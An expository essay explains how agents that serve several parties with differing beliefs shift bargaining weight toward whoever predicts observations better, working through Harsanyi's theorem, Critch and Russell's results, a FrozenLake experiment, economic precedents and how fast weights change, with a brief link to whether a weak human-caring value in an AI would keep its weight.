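# How an agent's subagents gain or lose bargaining weight as their predictions are tested

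## Bargaining weights, shared beliefs and Harsanyi's theorem

A composite agent is one decision-maker whose choices reflect several sets of goals. Examples include a robot that two people own together and a company with quarrelling founders, and some theories of mind treat a single person the same way. A composite agent must trade its sets of goals off against each other. The simplest method is to give each set a number, called its bargaining weight, and maximize the weighted total. If an agent gives one set of goals 1% of the weight today, what will that weight be after the agent has made a million observations?

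If the parties behind the goals have the same beliefs, the 1% stays at 1%, however much the agent learns. This follows from a theorem in John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if the parties' beliefs differ, an agent that wants to leave no party needlessly worse off has to shift weight toward whoever predicted the observations better.

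Training may leave an advanced AI system with several values, one of which might be a weak concern for human beings. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that even a very weak concern would be enough, with people living well on a millionth of the system's enormous resources. They argue that partly humanlike values differ from the full set of human values held at a low weight. But if an AI did hold the right value at a low weight, it would matter a great deal whether that weight stayed the same. The Alignment Forum's page on *Shard Theory* suggests that the learned parts of a large neural network may be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with one another. If so, results about bargaining weights could apply inside a single system.

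### The vocabulary

The formal results are about principals, the parties an agent acts for, such as the robot's two owners. A subagent is a part of a composite agent that has its own goals and possibly its own beliefs, such as the part of a dieter that wants dessert. A result about principals may not hold for subagents.

A party's utility is a number for how much it wants an outcome. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how preferences between gambles can determine these numbers. If someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, we can set the banana's utility at 1 and the coconut's at 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a fair coin toss for one of the other two, the strawberry's utility is 0.5. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of a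 strawberry at 0.5 or an apple at 0.3 therefore has an expected utility of 0.4.

A prior is what a party believes before seeing the observations. A doctor might think, before any test, that a patient has a 1% chance of some illness, which is odds of 1 to 99. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a prior, multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the observation is if the patient is ill than if she is well. If a positive result is ten times as likely when the patient is ill, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

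A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. A simple example is "take the bus if it is raining, and otherwise walk". A policy may also use chance, for instance by tossing a coin at the start to choose between two plans.

A policy is ex ante Pareto-optimal when no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs at the start. Critch and Russell give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Tossing a fair coin for the whole cake is not ex ante Pareto-optimal, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 15, while cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20. However the coin lands, though, the result is Pareto-optimal after the fact, because the loser can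 no longer be given any cake without taking it from the winner. A policy can also be optimal ex ante but not after the fact. For example, insuring a house may be ex ante optimal for a couple, but if the house does not burn down, both would have been better off without paying the premium.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch gives a practical reason to want a policy to be ex ante Pareto-optimal. Each party to a negotiation has some best alternative if the talks fail. If a plan could be improved for one party without making the other worse off, it may be worse for the first party than its alternative, and that party then leaves needlessly.

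A party's bargaining weight is the number that multiplies its expected utility in the sum the agent maximizes. If the robot maximizes 0.01 times Alice's expected utility plus 0.99 times Bob's, Alice's weight is 1%, and the weight odds (her weight divided by Bob's) are 1 to 99.

### What the theorem says

Harsanyi assumed that the group and each individual rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must equal a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant (Mongin 1994). The indifference assumption is a weak form of the Pareto condition, and it allows some weights to be zero or negative. A stronger form, which requires the group to prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for no one, makes all the weights positive.

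Critch and Russell give a version for policies. If two principals share the same beliefs, a policy $\pi$ is Pareto-optimal when, for some fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are not negative and add up to 1, it maximizes

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}[U_1;\pi] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[U_2;\pi],$$

and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes such a sum for some pair of weights. (A weight of exactly zero needs care, since the agent could then waste something that the zero-weight party wanted and lose nothing by its own reckoning.)

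The reason is geometric. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Because the agent can toss a weighted coin to choose between any two policies, it can also reach every point on the line segment between them, so the attainable points form a convex region. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the region's upper right-hand edge, called the Pareto frontier. Each point on the frontier has a straight line through it that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

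With the cake, the frontier has three corners, and the weights pick among them:

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Utility to Alice | Utility to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

Halving the cake always scores 20, whatever the weights. Giving it all to Bob scores 30 times his weight, which is more than 20 only if his weight is above 2/3, and the same goes for Alice. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot can toss a coin between them to reach the points between the corners. With a weight of 1%, Alice gets nothing. To get half the cake, she would need her weight odds to rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 2, roughly fiftyfold.

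When beliefs are shared, observations do not raise either party's weight. Critch and Russell show that after any history the agent should still maximize the same weighted sum, with expectations conditioned on that history. Alice and Bob gave every observation the same probability beforehand, so neither can turn out to have predicted better than the other. The robot keeps learning which actions serve Alice and which serve Bob, but the relative weight it gives their interests never changes.

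Much of this still holds if an agent only roughly satisfies the assumptions, according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), which proves that small violations of the Pareto condition lead to something close to a weighted sum. The result also covers more procedures than one might expect. Critch told Filan that many ways of combining preferences had once seemed to him like real alternatives to a weighted sum but turned out to be weighted sums.

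### Where the weights come from

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine what they should be. A weight also means little until the units of utility are fixed. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but the robot must then divide her weight odds by ten to keep making the same choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can even choose units that absorb the weights, so that the group simply adds up utilities. A weight of "one percent" therefore depends on the choice of units. The factor by which the odds change over time does not, because a change of units multiplies the odds today and the odds after a million observations by the same number.

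One way to put the parties' utilities on a common scale is to set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, then weight everyone equally. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) derives two versions of this rule from axioms. They differ in which outcomes the scale covers, and that choice can decide whether a minority party is outvoted. The paper uses an example from the economist David Pearce. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness; under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the scale covers only the available options, one extra toy takes each of the four from 0 to 1, and x wins by four to one. If it covers everything that could conceivably happen, including each of the four dying, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins.

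Bargaining theory offers other ways to choose. John Nash's solution, for example, accounts for what each party would get if the talks failed. Any point on the frontier that such a method selects implies some set of weights. No negotiation takes place in a trained neural network, and if its values have weights, they are presumably a by-product of training.

### Four things that people call "weight"

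The word "weight" has several uses, and an argument that is sound for one can be wrong for another. Harsanyi's theorem describes the bargaining weight, a multiplier in the sum that the agent maximizes.

A party's share is the part of the resources or decisions that goes to its goals. It depends on both the party's weight and the available options, so it need not equal the weight or even change with it. In the cake case, Alice gets half the cake with a weight of either 0.4 or 0.6, and none with a weight of 0.25. A share can also change while the weights stay the same. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights, and the robot discovers that the cake is full of nuts, so that Bob would get only a tenth of the utility he expected from any piece. Giving everything to Alice now scores 15 and halving the cake scores 11, so Bob gets no cake even though his weight is still one half.

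When philosophers give weight to a moral theory, they usually mean a credence, the probability that the theory is true. Someone who is 1% confident that insects have rights may act with some caution for that reason, and a good argument could change her credence. Bob's bargaining weight is not anyone's estimate of how likely his wishes are to be correct. The two are easy to confuse because Critch and Russell, for mathematical convenience, treat the weights as probabilities in their proofs, as if a biased coin had decided at the outset whose beliefs and utilities were the real ones.

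A bargaining weight also differs from the strength with which a situation triggers a motive. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre CHAI of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that past rewards have formed. Concern for a friend may be strong in the friend's company and faint at the office, without any change in how much the friend matters overall. A bargaining weight applies to the agent's whole policy, which covers both settings.

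### What shared beliefs do in the proof

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof of Harsanyi's theorem is short enough to follow in full, and it shows clearly where the assumption of shared beliefs is used. Alice and Bob each have a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the group's utility is 1 when both are at their best and 0 when both are at their worst. Let $w_1$ be the group's utility when Alice is at her best and Bob at his worst, and $w_2$ the reverse. Suppose one treat is worth $a$ to Alice and another is worth $b$ to Bob. The next step is to find $x$, the group's utility if both get their treats.

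Toss a fair coin for one of two lotteries. In the first, heads gives both of them their treats and tails leaves both at their worst. In the second, heads gives only Alice her treat and tails gives only Bob his. Alice has an even chance of a treat in either lottery, and so does Bob. Neither has any reason to prefer one, so by the Pareto condition the group must rank them equally. The first lottery is worth half of $x$. For the second, note that as long as Bob stays at his worst the group's ranking has to follow Alice's, which makes her treat alone worth $a w_1$; by the same reasoning Bob's treat alone is worth $b w_2$. The second lottery is therefore worth half of $a w_1 + b w_2$, and so

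$$x = a w_1 + b w_2 .$$

An egalitarian will object to the step where the group ranks the lotteries equally, because Alice and Bob always fare alike in the first lottery, but in the second, one of them always goes without. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers and economists accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. The objection is serious if the theorem is read as ethics, but it has less force against an arrangement that the parties design for themselves, where each considers only its own prospects.

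The same step needs Alice and Bob to agree about the coin. Suppose Bob thinks it has an 80% chance of landing heads. Alice gets her treat on heads in both lotteries, so she is still indifferent. But Bob now sees an 80% chance of a treat in the first lottery and a 20% chance in the second, so he much prefers the first. He is no longer indifferent, and the proof cannot continue. This disagreement cannot arise in Harsanyi's own setting, because the probabilities are given as part of the lottery. Critch remarked to Filan that the theorem assumes, without openly stating it, that everyone has access to the facts.

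Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler report that several authors had tried to extend Harsanyi's theorem to people with their own subjective probabilities and had found it impossible. According to Peitler and Schlag, some economists respond by weakening the Pareto condition, and others by relaxing the requirement that the group itself be rational in the ordinary sense. Critch and Russell keep the Pareto condition, judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and let the weights change.

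## Why Pareto optimality moves weight toward the better predictor

Critch and Russell's main example is the cake problem, except that Alice and Bob now disagree about the cake's colour. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob gives red 10% and green 90%. Neither cares about the colour, so the whole cake, half and none are still worth 30, 20 and 0 to each. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

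### A bet on the colour of a cake

Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, who is just as sure that the cake is green, also expects 27. Cutting the cake in half would give each of them 20, so both prefer the bet, even though they know that one of them will get nothing. Tossing a fair coin for the cake was worth only 15 to each, because they agreed that each had a 50% chance of winning.

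A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. After seeing the cake, it maximizes $r$ times Alice's utility plus $1-r$ times Bob's, with the same $r$ for either colour. Colour doesn't affect how much either of them values a slice, so the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 are the same for red and green cakes. Alice expects 0 if $r$ is below 1/3, Bob expects 0 if $r$ is above 2/3, and each expects 20 if $r$ is in between.

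The remaining cases are the ties. At exactly 1/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But neither option gives Alice more than 20, so she can't expect more than 20 however the robot breaks the tie. (The appendix to Critch and Russell's paper mistakenly says that Alice reaches 20 when the robot always gives the cake to Bob. She reaches it when the robot always halves the cake.) At exactly 2/3, the same argument applies to Bob. So for every fixed weight, the bet is strictly better for at least one of them.

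If the weights can change, the robot starts with equal weights and, when it sees the cake, multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the cake's colour. If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's goes from 1:1 to 9:1. Her weight is then 90%, well above 2/3, so she gets the cake. If the cake is green, Bob's weight rises to 90% and he gets it, so the robot carries out the bet.

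Working through the other starting weights in the same way gives all the corners of the new Pareto frontier:

| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 (about 5%) | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 (about 18%) | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 (about 82%) | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
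| 9/11 to 18/19 (about 95%) | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

If Alice starts with a weight of 10%, her odds are 1 to 9. A red cake raises them to 9 to 9, so she gets half, whereas the same weight got her nothing when she and Bob had the same beliefs. If she starts at 1%, a red cake raises her odds only from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11, and she still gets nothing. Now that their beliefs differ, always halving the cake is no longer Pareto optimal.

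### Deriving the theorem

The proof starts from the geometric picture of Harsanyi's theorem, with one change. Each policy is still a point with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, but now Alice's figure comes from Alice's beliefs and Bob's from Bob's. The robot can still toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, so the region of attainable points is still convex. A Pareto-optimal policy $\pi$ therefore maximizes

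$$w_1 V_1(\pi) + w_2 V_2(\pi)$$

for some pair of weights, where $V_1(\pi)$ is the utility that Alice expects from the policy by her own probabilities, and $V_2(\pi)$ is the utility that Bob expects from it by his.

The weights in this sum are fixed and apply to whole policies, compared at the start. But as the robot makes observations, the weight each party has in its next decision changes. Critch and Russell reinterpret the sum to find this weight.

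Suppose a single decision-maker believes that someone tossed a biased coin before anything else happened, and never sees the result. With probability $w_1$ the coin landed heads, in which case the world works as Alice believes and Alice's utilities are the right ones to pursue. With probability $w_2$ it landed tails, and the same is true of Bob's beliefs and utilities. To this decision-maker, a policy is worth $w_1$ times what Alice expects from it plus $w_2$ times what Bob expects from it, which is the sum above. So a policy that is Pareto-optimal for the two parties is also optimal for this one ordinary decision-maker.

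An ordinary decision-maker should update on observations by Bayes' rule and, after any history it considers possible, continue in whatever way is best given what it has seen. The second requirement is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. A red cake is nine times as likely if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails, so seeing one multiplies the decision-maker's odds of heads by nine. The probability of heads is also the multiplier on Alice's utility, so her weight odds rise by the same factor.

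In general, at step $i$ the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$w_1\,P_1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\;\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid h_i, a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\;\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid h_i, a].$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are Alice's and Bob's starting weights. The history $h_i$ consists of everything the agent has observed up to step $i$, written $o_{\le i}$, and the actions it took before that step, written $a_{<i}$. Alice's likelihood, $P_1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$, is the probability she assigned to those observations if the agent took those actions. $\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid h_i, a]$ is the utility Alice would expect if she knew the history and the agent now took action $a$ and followed its policy afterwards. The terms with subscript 2 are the corresponding quantities for Bob.

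The "do" notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, keeps the agent's own choices out of the scoring. Suppose the robot opens a window and the room gets cold. The formula compares how well Alice and Bob predicted the cold, given an open window. Neither gets credit for guessing that the robot would open it.

If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the robot gives Alice the whole cake, because that option scores highest, at 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5. Halving the cake scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5.

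Dividing one party's multiplier by the other's gives the rule for the weight odds:

$$\text{weight odds after } h_i \;=\; \frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\frac{P_1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}{P_2(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}.$$

This bet-settling can also be explained without the coin. When Alice and Bob negotiate, a promise of cake is worth most to whoever thinks the promise will come due. Bob thinks a red cake is unlikely, so he expects to lose little by giving up his claim to it, while Alice expects to gain a lot. As long as they disagree about something the robot will observe, such a trade may be available, and a policy that fails to make it is not Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell expect the same tendency in ordinary contracts. For example, an author who is sure that her novel will sell and a publisher who doubts it can both be happy with a small advance and high royalties.

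If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their likelihoods are equal after every history, so the ratio is always 1 and the weight odds never change, which is Harsanyi's result. The weights also stay fixed if the parties disagree only about matters that no observation bears on. If Alice believes in an afterlife and Bob does not, but they expect the same things to happen in this world, nothing the robot sees will shift weight toward either of them.

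By the theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy has this form for some starting weights. Conversely, any policy of this form is Pareto-optimal, with the same caution as before about weights of zero. The theorem holds for any number of parties and doesn't require a party's utility to be a sum of separate rewards at each step, so a party may care about the history as a whole.

### Two odd consequences

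The agent judges what is good for Alice by her own beliefs, updated on what it has seen, not by Bob's beliefs or an average. Suppose Alice and Bob both have colds. Alice believes that herbal tea will cure hers, and Bob believes that only rest will cure his. When the agent considers how to help Alice, it assumes the tea will work. If tea then fails several times, her beliefs shift away from tea, but her weight also falls, because Bob expected the tea to fail. The agent then gives less weight to everything Alice wants, including things unrelated to colds. Critch (2017), who gave the first version of the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this a little counterintuitive, since a better forecast seems like a reason to trust someone's predictions, not to serve their wishes.

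The agent may also use resources to learn facts that are useful only for settling the bet. Critch and Russell mention two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any important decision on the answer, but whoever holds the money now needs to look it up. In the cake example, suppose the cake is in a closed box. If the robot can't see the colour, the best it can do with equal weights is to halve the cake, which gives each person 20 units of utility. If it opens the box, each person expects 27. So each would accept any loss below 7 units for the robot to learn a colour that neither cares about.

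Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) describe a bet that wastes money. Two friends disagree about whether a pillow contains natural or artificial down, and each is 90% sure of being right. They bet $100, and they can settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open and splitting the $50 cost of a new one. Each expects to gain $55 (90% of $100, minus 10% of $100, minus $25), so both want to go ahead, even though together they are certain to lose $50. A robot that served the two friends and followed the theorem would cut open the pillow.

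### What the theorem assumes

Critch and Russell call it a critical assumption that the parties have common knowledge of each other's priors. Alice knows what Bob believes, Bob knows that she knows, and so on, and they still disagree. This rules out the most common reason for disagreeing, that one person has seen something the other hasn't. If Bob is 90% sure that the cake is green because he looked through the bakery window, Alice should treat his confidence as evidence, and then they may have nothing left to bet on. Critch suggests that in such a case Alice might trade some of her weight for Bob's information, but he leaves the design of such trades as an open problem. Parts of a single mind presumably draw on the same senses. If they all have free access to that sensory information, any lasting disagreement must come from different starting assumptions or different ways of interpreting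 the evidence.

The agent also needs a perfect memory, because a party's weight depends on everything that has happened since the start. It doesn't have to replay that history at each step if it keeps a running record of the weight odds and each party's current beliefs. An agent that lost track of the odds and returned to its starting weights would no longer follow a Pareto-optimal policy.

The parties choose the policy once, at the start, and then leave the agent to carry it out. After a red cake, Bob would like to renegotiate, but in the model he can't. Critch and Russell point out that real principals usually stay around and keep some control, and they leave that case for future work. Critch also notes that the agent and its environment are sharply separated in the model. This separation may not exist for an AI system that others can copy or simulate, and he ranks the problem as the hardest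 of the six he lists.

Besides these conditions on the parties and the agent, the "must" in the theorem depends on the agent's policy being ex ante Pareto-optimal. An agent whose policy no one bargained over could have fixed weights without logical contradiction. It would only miss some bets that all its parties would have wanted at the start.

### A change of weights that feels like a moral discovery

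The hidden coin, which decides both how the world works and what is worth wanting, is a device for the proof, and no one believes it exists. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch considers what it would be like to be an agent that reasons as if it did.

Imagine a woman with two outlooks, one that believes strangers are mostly honest and values generosity towards them, and another that believes strangers mostly cheat and values looking after one's own. She lends money and tools to new neighbours for ten years, and nearly all of them return what they borrowed. If she behaves like a Pareto-optimal mixture of the two outlooks, the generous one gains weight, even in decisions where nobody's honesty is in question, such as whether to leave money to a distant charity. She was unsure whether to be generous, and is now more sure that she should be. Critch suggests that from the inside,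 this might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question.

But her observations were all about whether neighbours return ladders. They bear on the charity only because her generous side happened to hold the more accurate belief about neighbours. Critch acknowledges that people often regard such a mixture of "is" and "ought" as a type error, and he calls the coin a fiction that creates a correlation between the two. His explanation of why many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions is a guess, and he offers no psychological evidence for it. If the guess is right, a person could feel that she had discovered a moral truth when one part of her had only gained weight by predicting better.

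### An experiment on a frozen lake

In a follow-up paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the theorem. They used FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. They could make the ice grippy, so that every move works, or slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

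The agent served two principals. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed the ice was grippy, while principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery. The agent could see its own position but did not know which principal was right about the ice. The researchers modeled the problem as a single decision-maker uncertain about the hidden coin, and solved it with a standard planning algorithm that computed the best actions at 331 sample values of the agent's belief.

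In the first run the ice was grippy, and the agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right-hand corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight moves without slipping, and it turned downward and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1, and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25. Eight successes multiplied that ratio by about six.

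In another run, with the same policy on slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Later events could not have raised that weight, because any number times zero is zero.

Desai and colleagues then looked at both runs from the losing principal's side, since a party that expects to lose may be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point along a path, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if the losing principal's beliefs were correct, and averaged the reward. On the grippy ice, Principal 2 kept expecting a good chance of reaching goal 2, because it believed one move in five would fail and a single slip would give it all the weight. Its expectations dropped sharply only when the agent turned at the ninth frame. On the slippery ice, Principal 1 could see after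 one move that the agent would never go to goal 1.

The experiment shows that a planner can carry out the theorem's policy and that weight shifts as expected in a simple case. It is not evidence that AI systems in general behave this way. The researchers wrote the weights and the two sets of beliefs into the agent, so bet-settling was bound to appear if the planner worked. An experiment on a grid with two goals also can't show whether training would ever produce an agent with this structure.

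### What economists already knew

Economists had met the same pattern decades earlier, in groups that share money. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied how insurance companies can trade risks with one another. He found that if each company simply maximizes its own utility at the going price, the market will not in general reach a Pareto-optimal state, and the companies have to negotiate to get there. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, gives the condition for sharing a risk efficiently when people's beliefs differ. In each possible state of the world $s$, the quantity

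$$\lambda_j \times p_j(s) \times u_j'(c_j(s))$$

must be the same for every member $j$ of the group. Here $\lambda_j$ is the member's weight, $p_j(s)$ is the probability that the member gave to that state, and $u_j'(c_j(s))$ is the value to the member of one more dollar on top of the $c_j(s)$ dollars that he or she receives there. If the quantity were higher for Alice than for Bob, the group could improve matters by promising Alice a little more money in that state and making it up to Bob elsewhere. The first two factors are a starting weight multiplied by a likelihood, as in Critch and Russell's formula.

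Robert Wilson called such a group a syndicate, and asked in 1968 when a syndicate acts as if it were a single rational person. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example in which two people will share some money after they observe a number $s$ between 0 and 1. One thinks all values are equally likely, and the other expects high values, with a probability density of $2s$. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that a given percentage increase in money is always worth the same to them. With equal weights, an efficient contract gives them shares in the ratio 1 to $2s$, which is the ratio of their likelihoods. The second person gets 64% of the money if $s$ turns out to be 0.9, but only 17% if it is 0.1.

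This syndicate acts like one person with logarithmic utility whose forecast is the average of the two members' forecasts. But if the second person's utility is instead the square root of money, no single forecast and utility function would produce the group's choices. Wilson believed that, when beliefs differ, a syndicate acts like a single person if and only if everyone's share in each state is linear in the group's wealth. Amershi and Stoeckenius found a three-person counterexample and showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983) that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary.

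### Why averaging does not work

A group can't, in general, avoid all this by averaging its members' beliefs into one forecast, averaging their utilities into one set of goals, and then acting like a single rational person. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also required the group to accept any belief that all the members shared, and always to choose a Pareto-optimal option. The only way of combining beliefs that met these conditions was dictatorial, meaning that the group adopted one member's beliefs.

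If the robot in the cake example averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs and utilities, it gives red a probability of 50%, which removes the disagreement that made the bet attractive. Halving the cake then scores 20 whatever the colour, and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot halves the cake. Alice and Bob each expect 20, when they could have expected 27 from the bet.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar conclusions in the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Under weak versions of the Pareto condition, one member must be a dictator in some form if the members' beliefs or utilities are sufficiently independent of one another. Under the strong version, no solution exists, not even dictatorship, unless the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities. Mongin also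 found that other solutions may exist when the independence condition fails.

These results don't apply to Critch and Russell's agent because it never combines beliefs separately from utilities. The hidden coin ties Alice's utilities to Alice's beliefs and Bob's to Bob's. The agent still maximizes expected utility, but what it counts as good depends on how the coin landed, and therefore on what it learns about the world. Gollier finds that a group that shares risks efficiently also generally acts like a person whose utility function depends on the state of the world, even if no member's does. He also explains why a group can't settle its beliefs without considering who has something at stake. If the others have fully insured one member against a risk, that member's opinion about the risk should not affect what the group does.

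Other economists give up part of the Pareto condition instead. Gilboa and colleagues restrict it to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities, which lets the group average beliefs and utilities separately. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also weakens it and requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. He finds that the group must average its members' values in the ordinary way but combine their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying powers of their probabilities. In the cake example, with equal weights, this again gives red a 50% chance, and the robot halves the cake. Under either approach, a party's good predictions do not give its goals more weight. So whether evidence can change how much a minority value counts depends on which version of the Pareto condition the agent satisfies.

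### What was new in 2017

The central idea had precedents, and so did its extension over time. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, derived a policy for a solvable special case of a syndicate that pays out money in stages, and found that the group acted like an individual whose probabilities combined the members'. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that when consumption is divided Pareto-optimally among people with different beliefs, their beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run. Critch and Russell reviewed work on social choice, bargaining and planning with several objectives, and observed that none of it dealt with parties whose beliefs differ, but they did not cite Borch or Wilson.

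Critch and Russell added a version for an agent that acts. In the economic models, a group divides money or goods, and in the simplest ones it then waits to see which state of the world occurs. Critch and Russell's agent sees only part of the world, and its actions affect what it sees next. Its choices need not involve anything divisible, so it may have to go to one goal or the other, as on the frozen lake. The hidden coin also turns the problem into a standard one that existing planning methods can solve, at least when it is small. Critch and Russell say that the theorem is not very sophisticated mathematically, and they take its simplicity as a sign that more results of this kind are easy to find.

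They wanted such results for a practical reason. Critch then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement of his first version, *New paper*, explains that groups developing AI have a strong interest in cooperating instead of racing one another. These groups are more likely to cooperate if a jointly owned system can offer each of them something better than a plain compromise. A policy that settles bets does this because each group expects its own predictions to come true.

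## How fast a weight grows or collapses, and when it settles

On the frozen lake, eight moves multiplied one principal's weight odds by about six. At that pace, a principal that started with 1% of the weight would overtake the other after 21 moves. But those two principals disagreed a lot, and neither could learn. The odds move more slowly when principals disagree less, and they may stop moving if the principals learn from what they see.

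### The log-odds law

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot watches someone flip a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Alice starts with weight odds of 1 to 99. She always gives heads a 70% chance, and Bob always gives it 60%. Each heads multiplies Alice's odds by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and each tails multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The logarithm of the odds is easier to follow, because multiplying the odds by a number adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. Each heads adds 0.1542 to Alice's log odds, and each tails subtracts 0.2877 (these are natural logarithms). Since 70% of the flips land heads, the average change per flip is

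$$0.7 \times 0.1542 - 0.3 \times 0.2877 \approx 0.0216 .$$

Alice's odds of 1 to 99 have a logarithm of about −4.595, and even odds have a logarithm of 0. At a gain of 0.0216 per flip, she and Bob have equal weight after about 213 flips. If they swap forecasts, so that Alice says 60%, her log odds fall by 0.0216 per flip, and her odds reach one in a million after about 427 flips.

The general rule uses relative entropy, the average amount of log likelihood that a party loses per observation by not knowing the true probabilities. If $q_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$ and $p_s$ is the probability that the party gives it, the party's relative entropy is

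$$I_q(p) = \sum_s q_s \log \frac{q_s}{p_s}.$$

A party's relative entropy is zero if its probabilities are exactly right, and positive otherwise. On average, each observation changes the log of Alice's weight odds by Bob's relative entropy minus Alice's. In the coin example, Bob's is 0.0216 and Alice's is zero. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture with simulations, derives the same law for a planner who divides goods between two people with different beliefs.

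The actual odds vary around this trend. About 149 of the first 213 flips should land heads, but if only 142 do, Alice's odds are still about 1 to 23. In roughly two runs out of three, her odds after 213 flips will be between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1. The trend grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so the trend eventually dominates.

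The following table shows how long it takes Alice, who is right, to reach equal weight.

| Bob's forecast of heads | Flips needed if Alice starts at 1% | Flips needed if she starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 | 168 |
| 60% | 213 | 640 |
| 65% | 820 | 2,450 |
| 69% | 19,500 | 58,700 |

A starting weight of one in a million instead of one in a hundred only triples the wait. The size of Bob's error matters much more. Shrinking it from ten percentage points to one makes the wait about ninety times as long. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses a standard inequality that helps explain this. For a coin, relative entropy is at least twice the square of the error in the probability, so an error of 0.1 means a relative entropy of at least 0.02 per flip.

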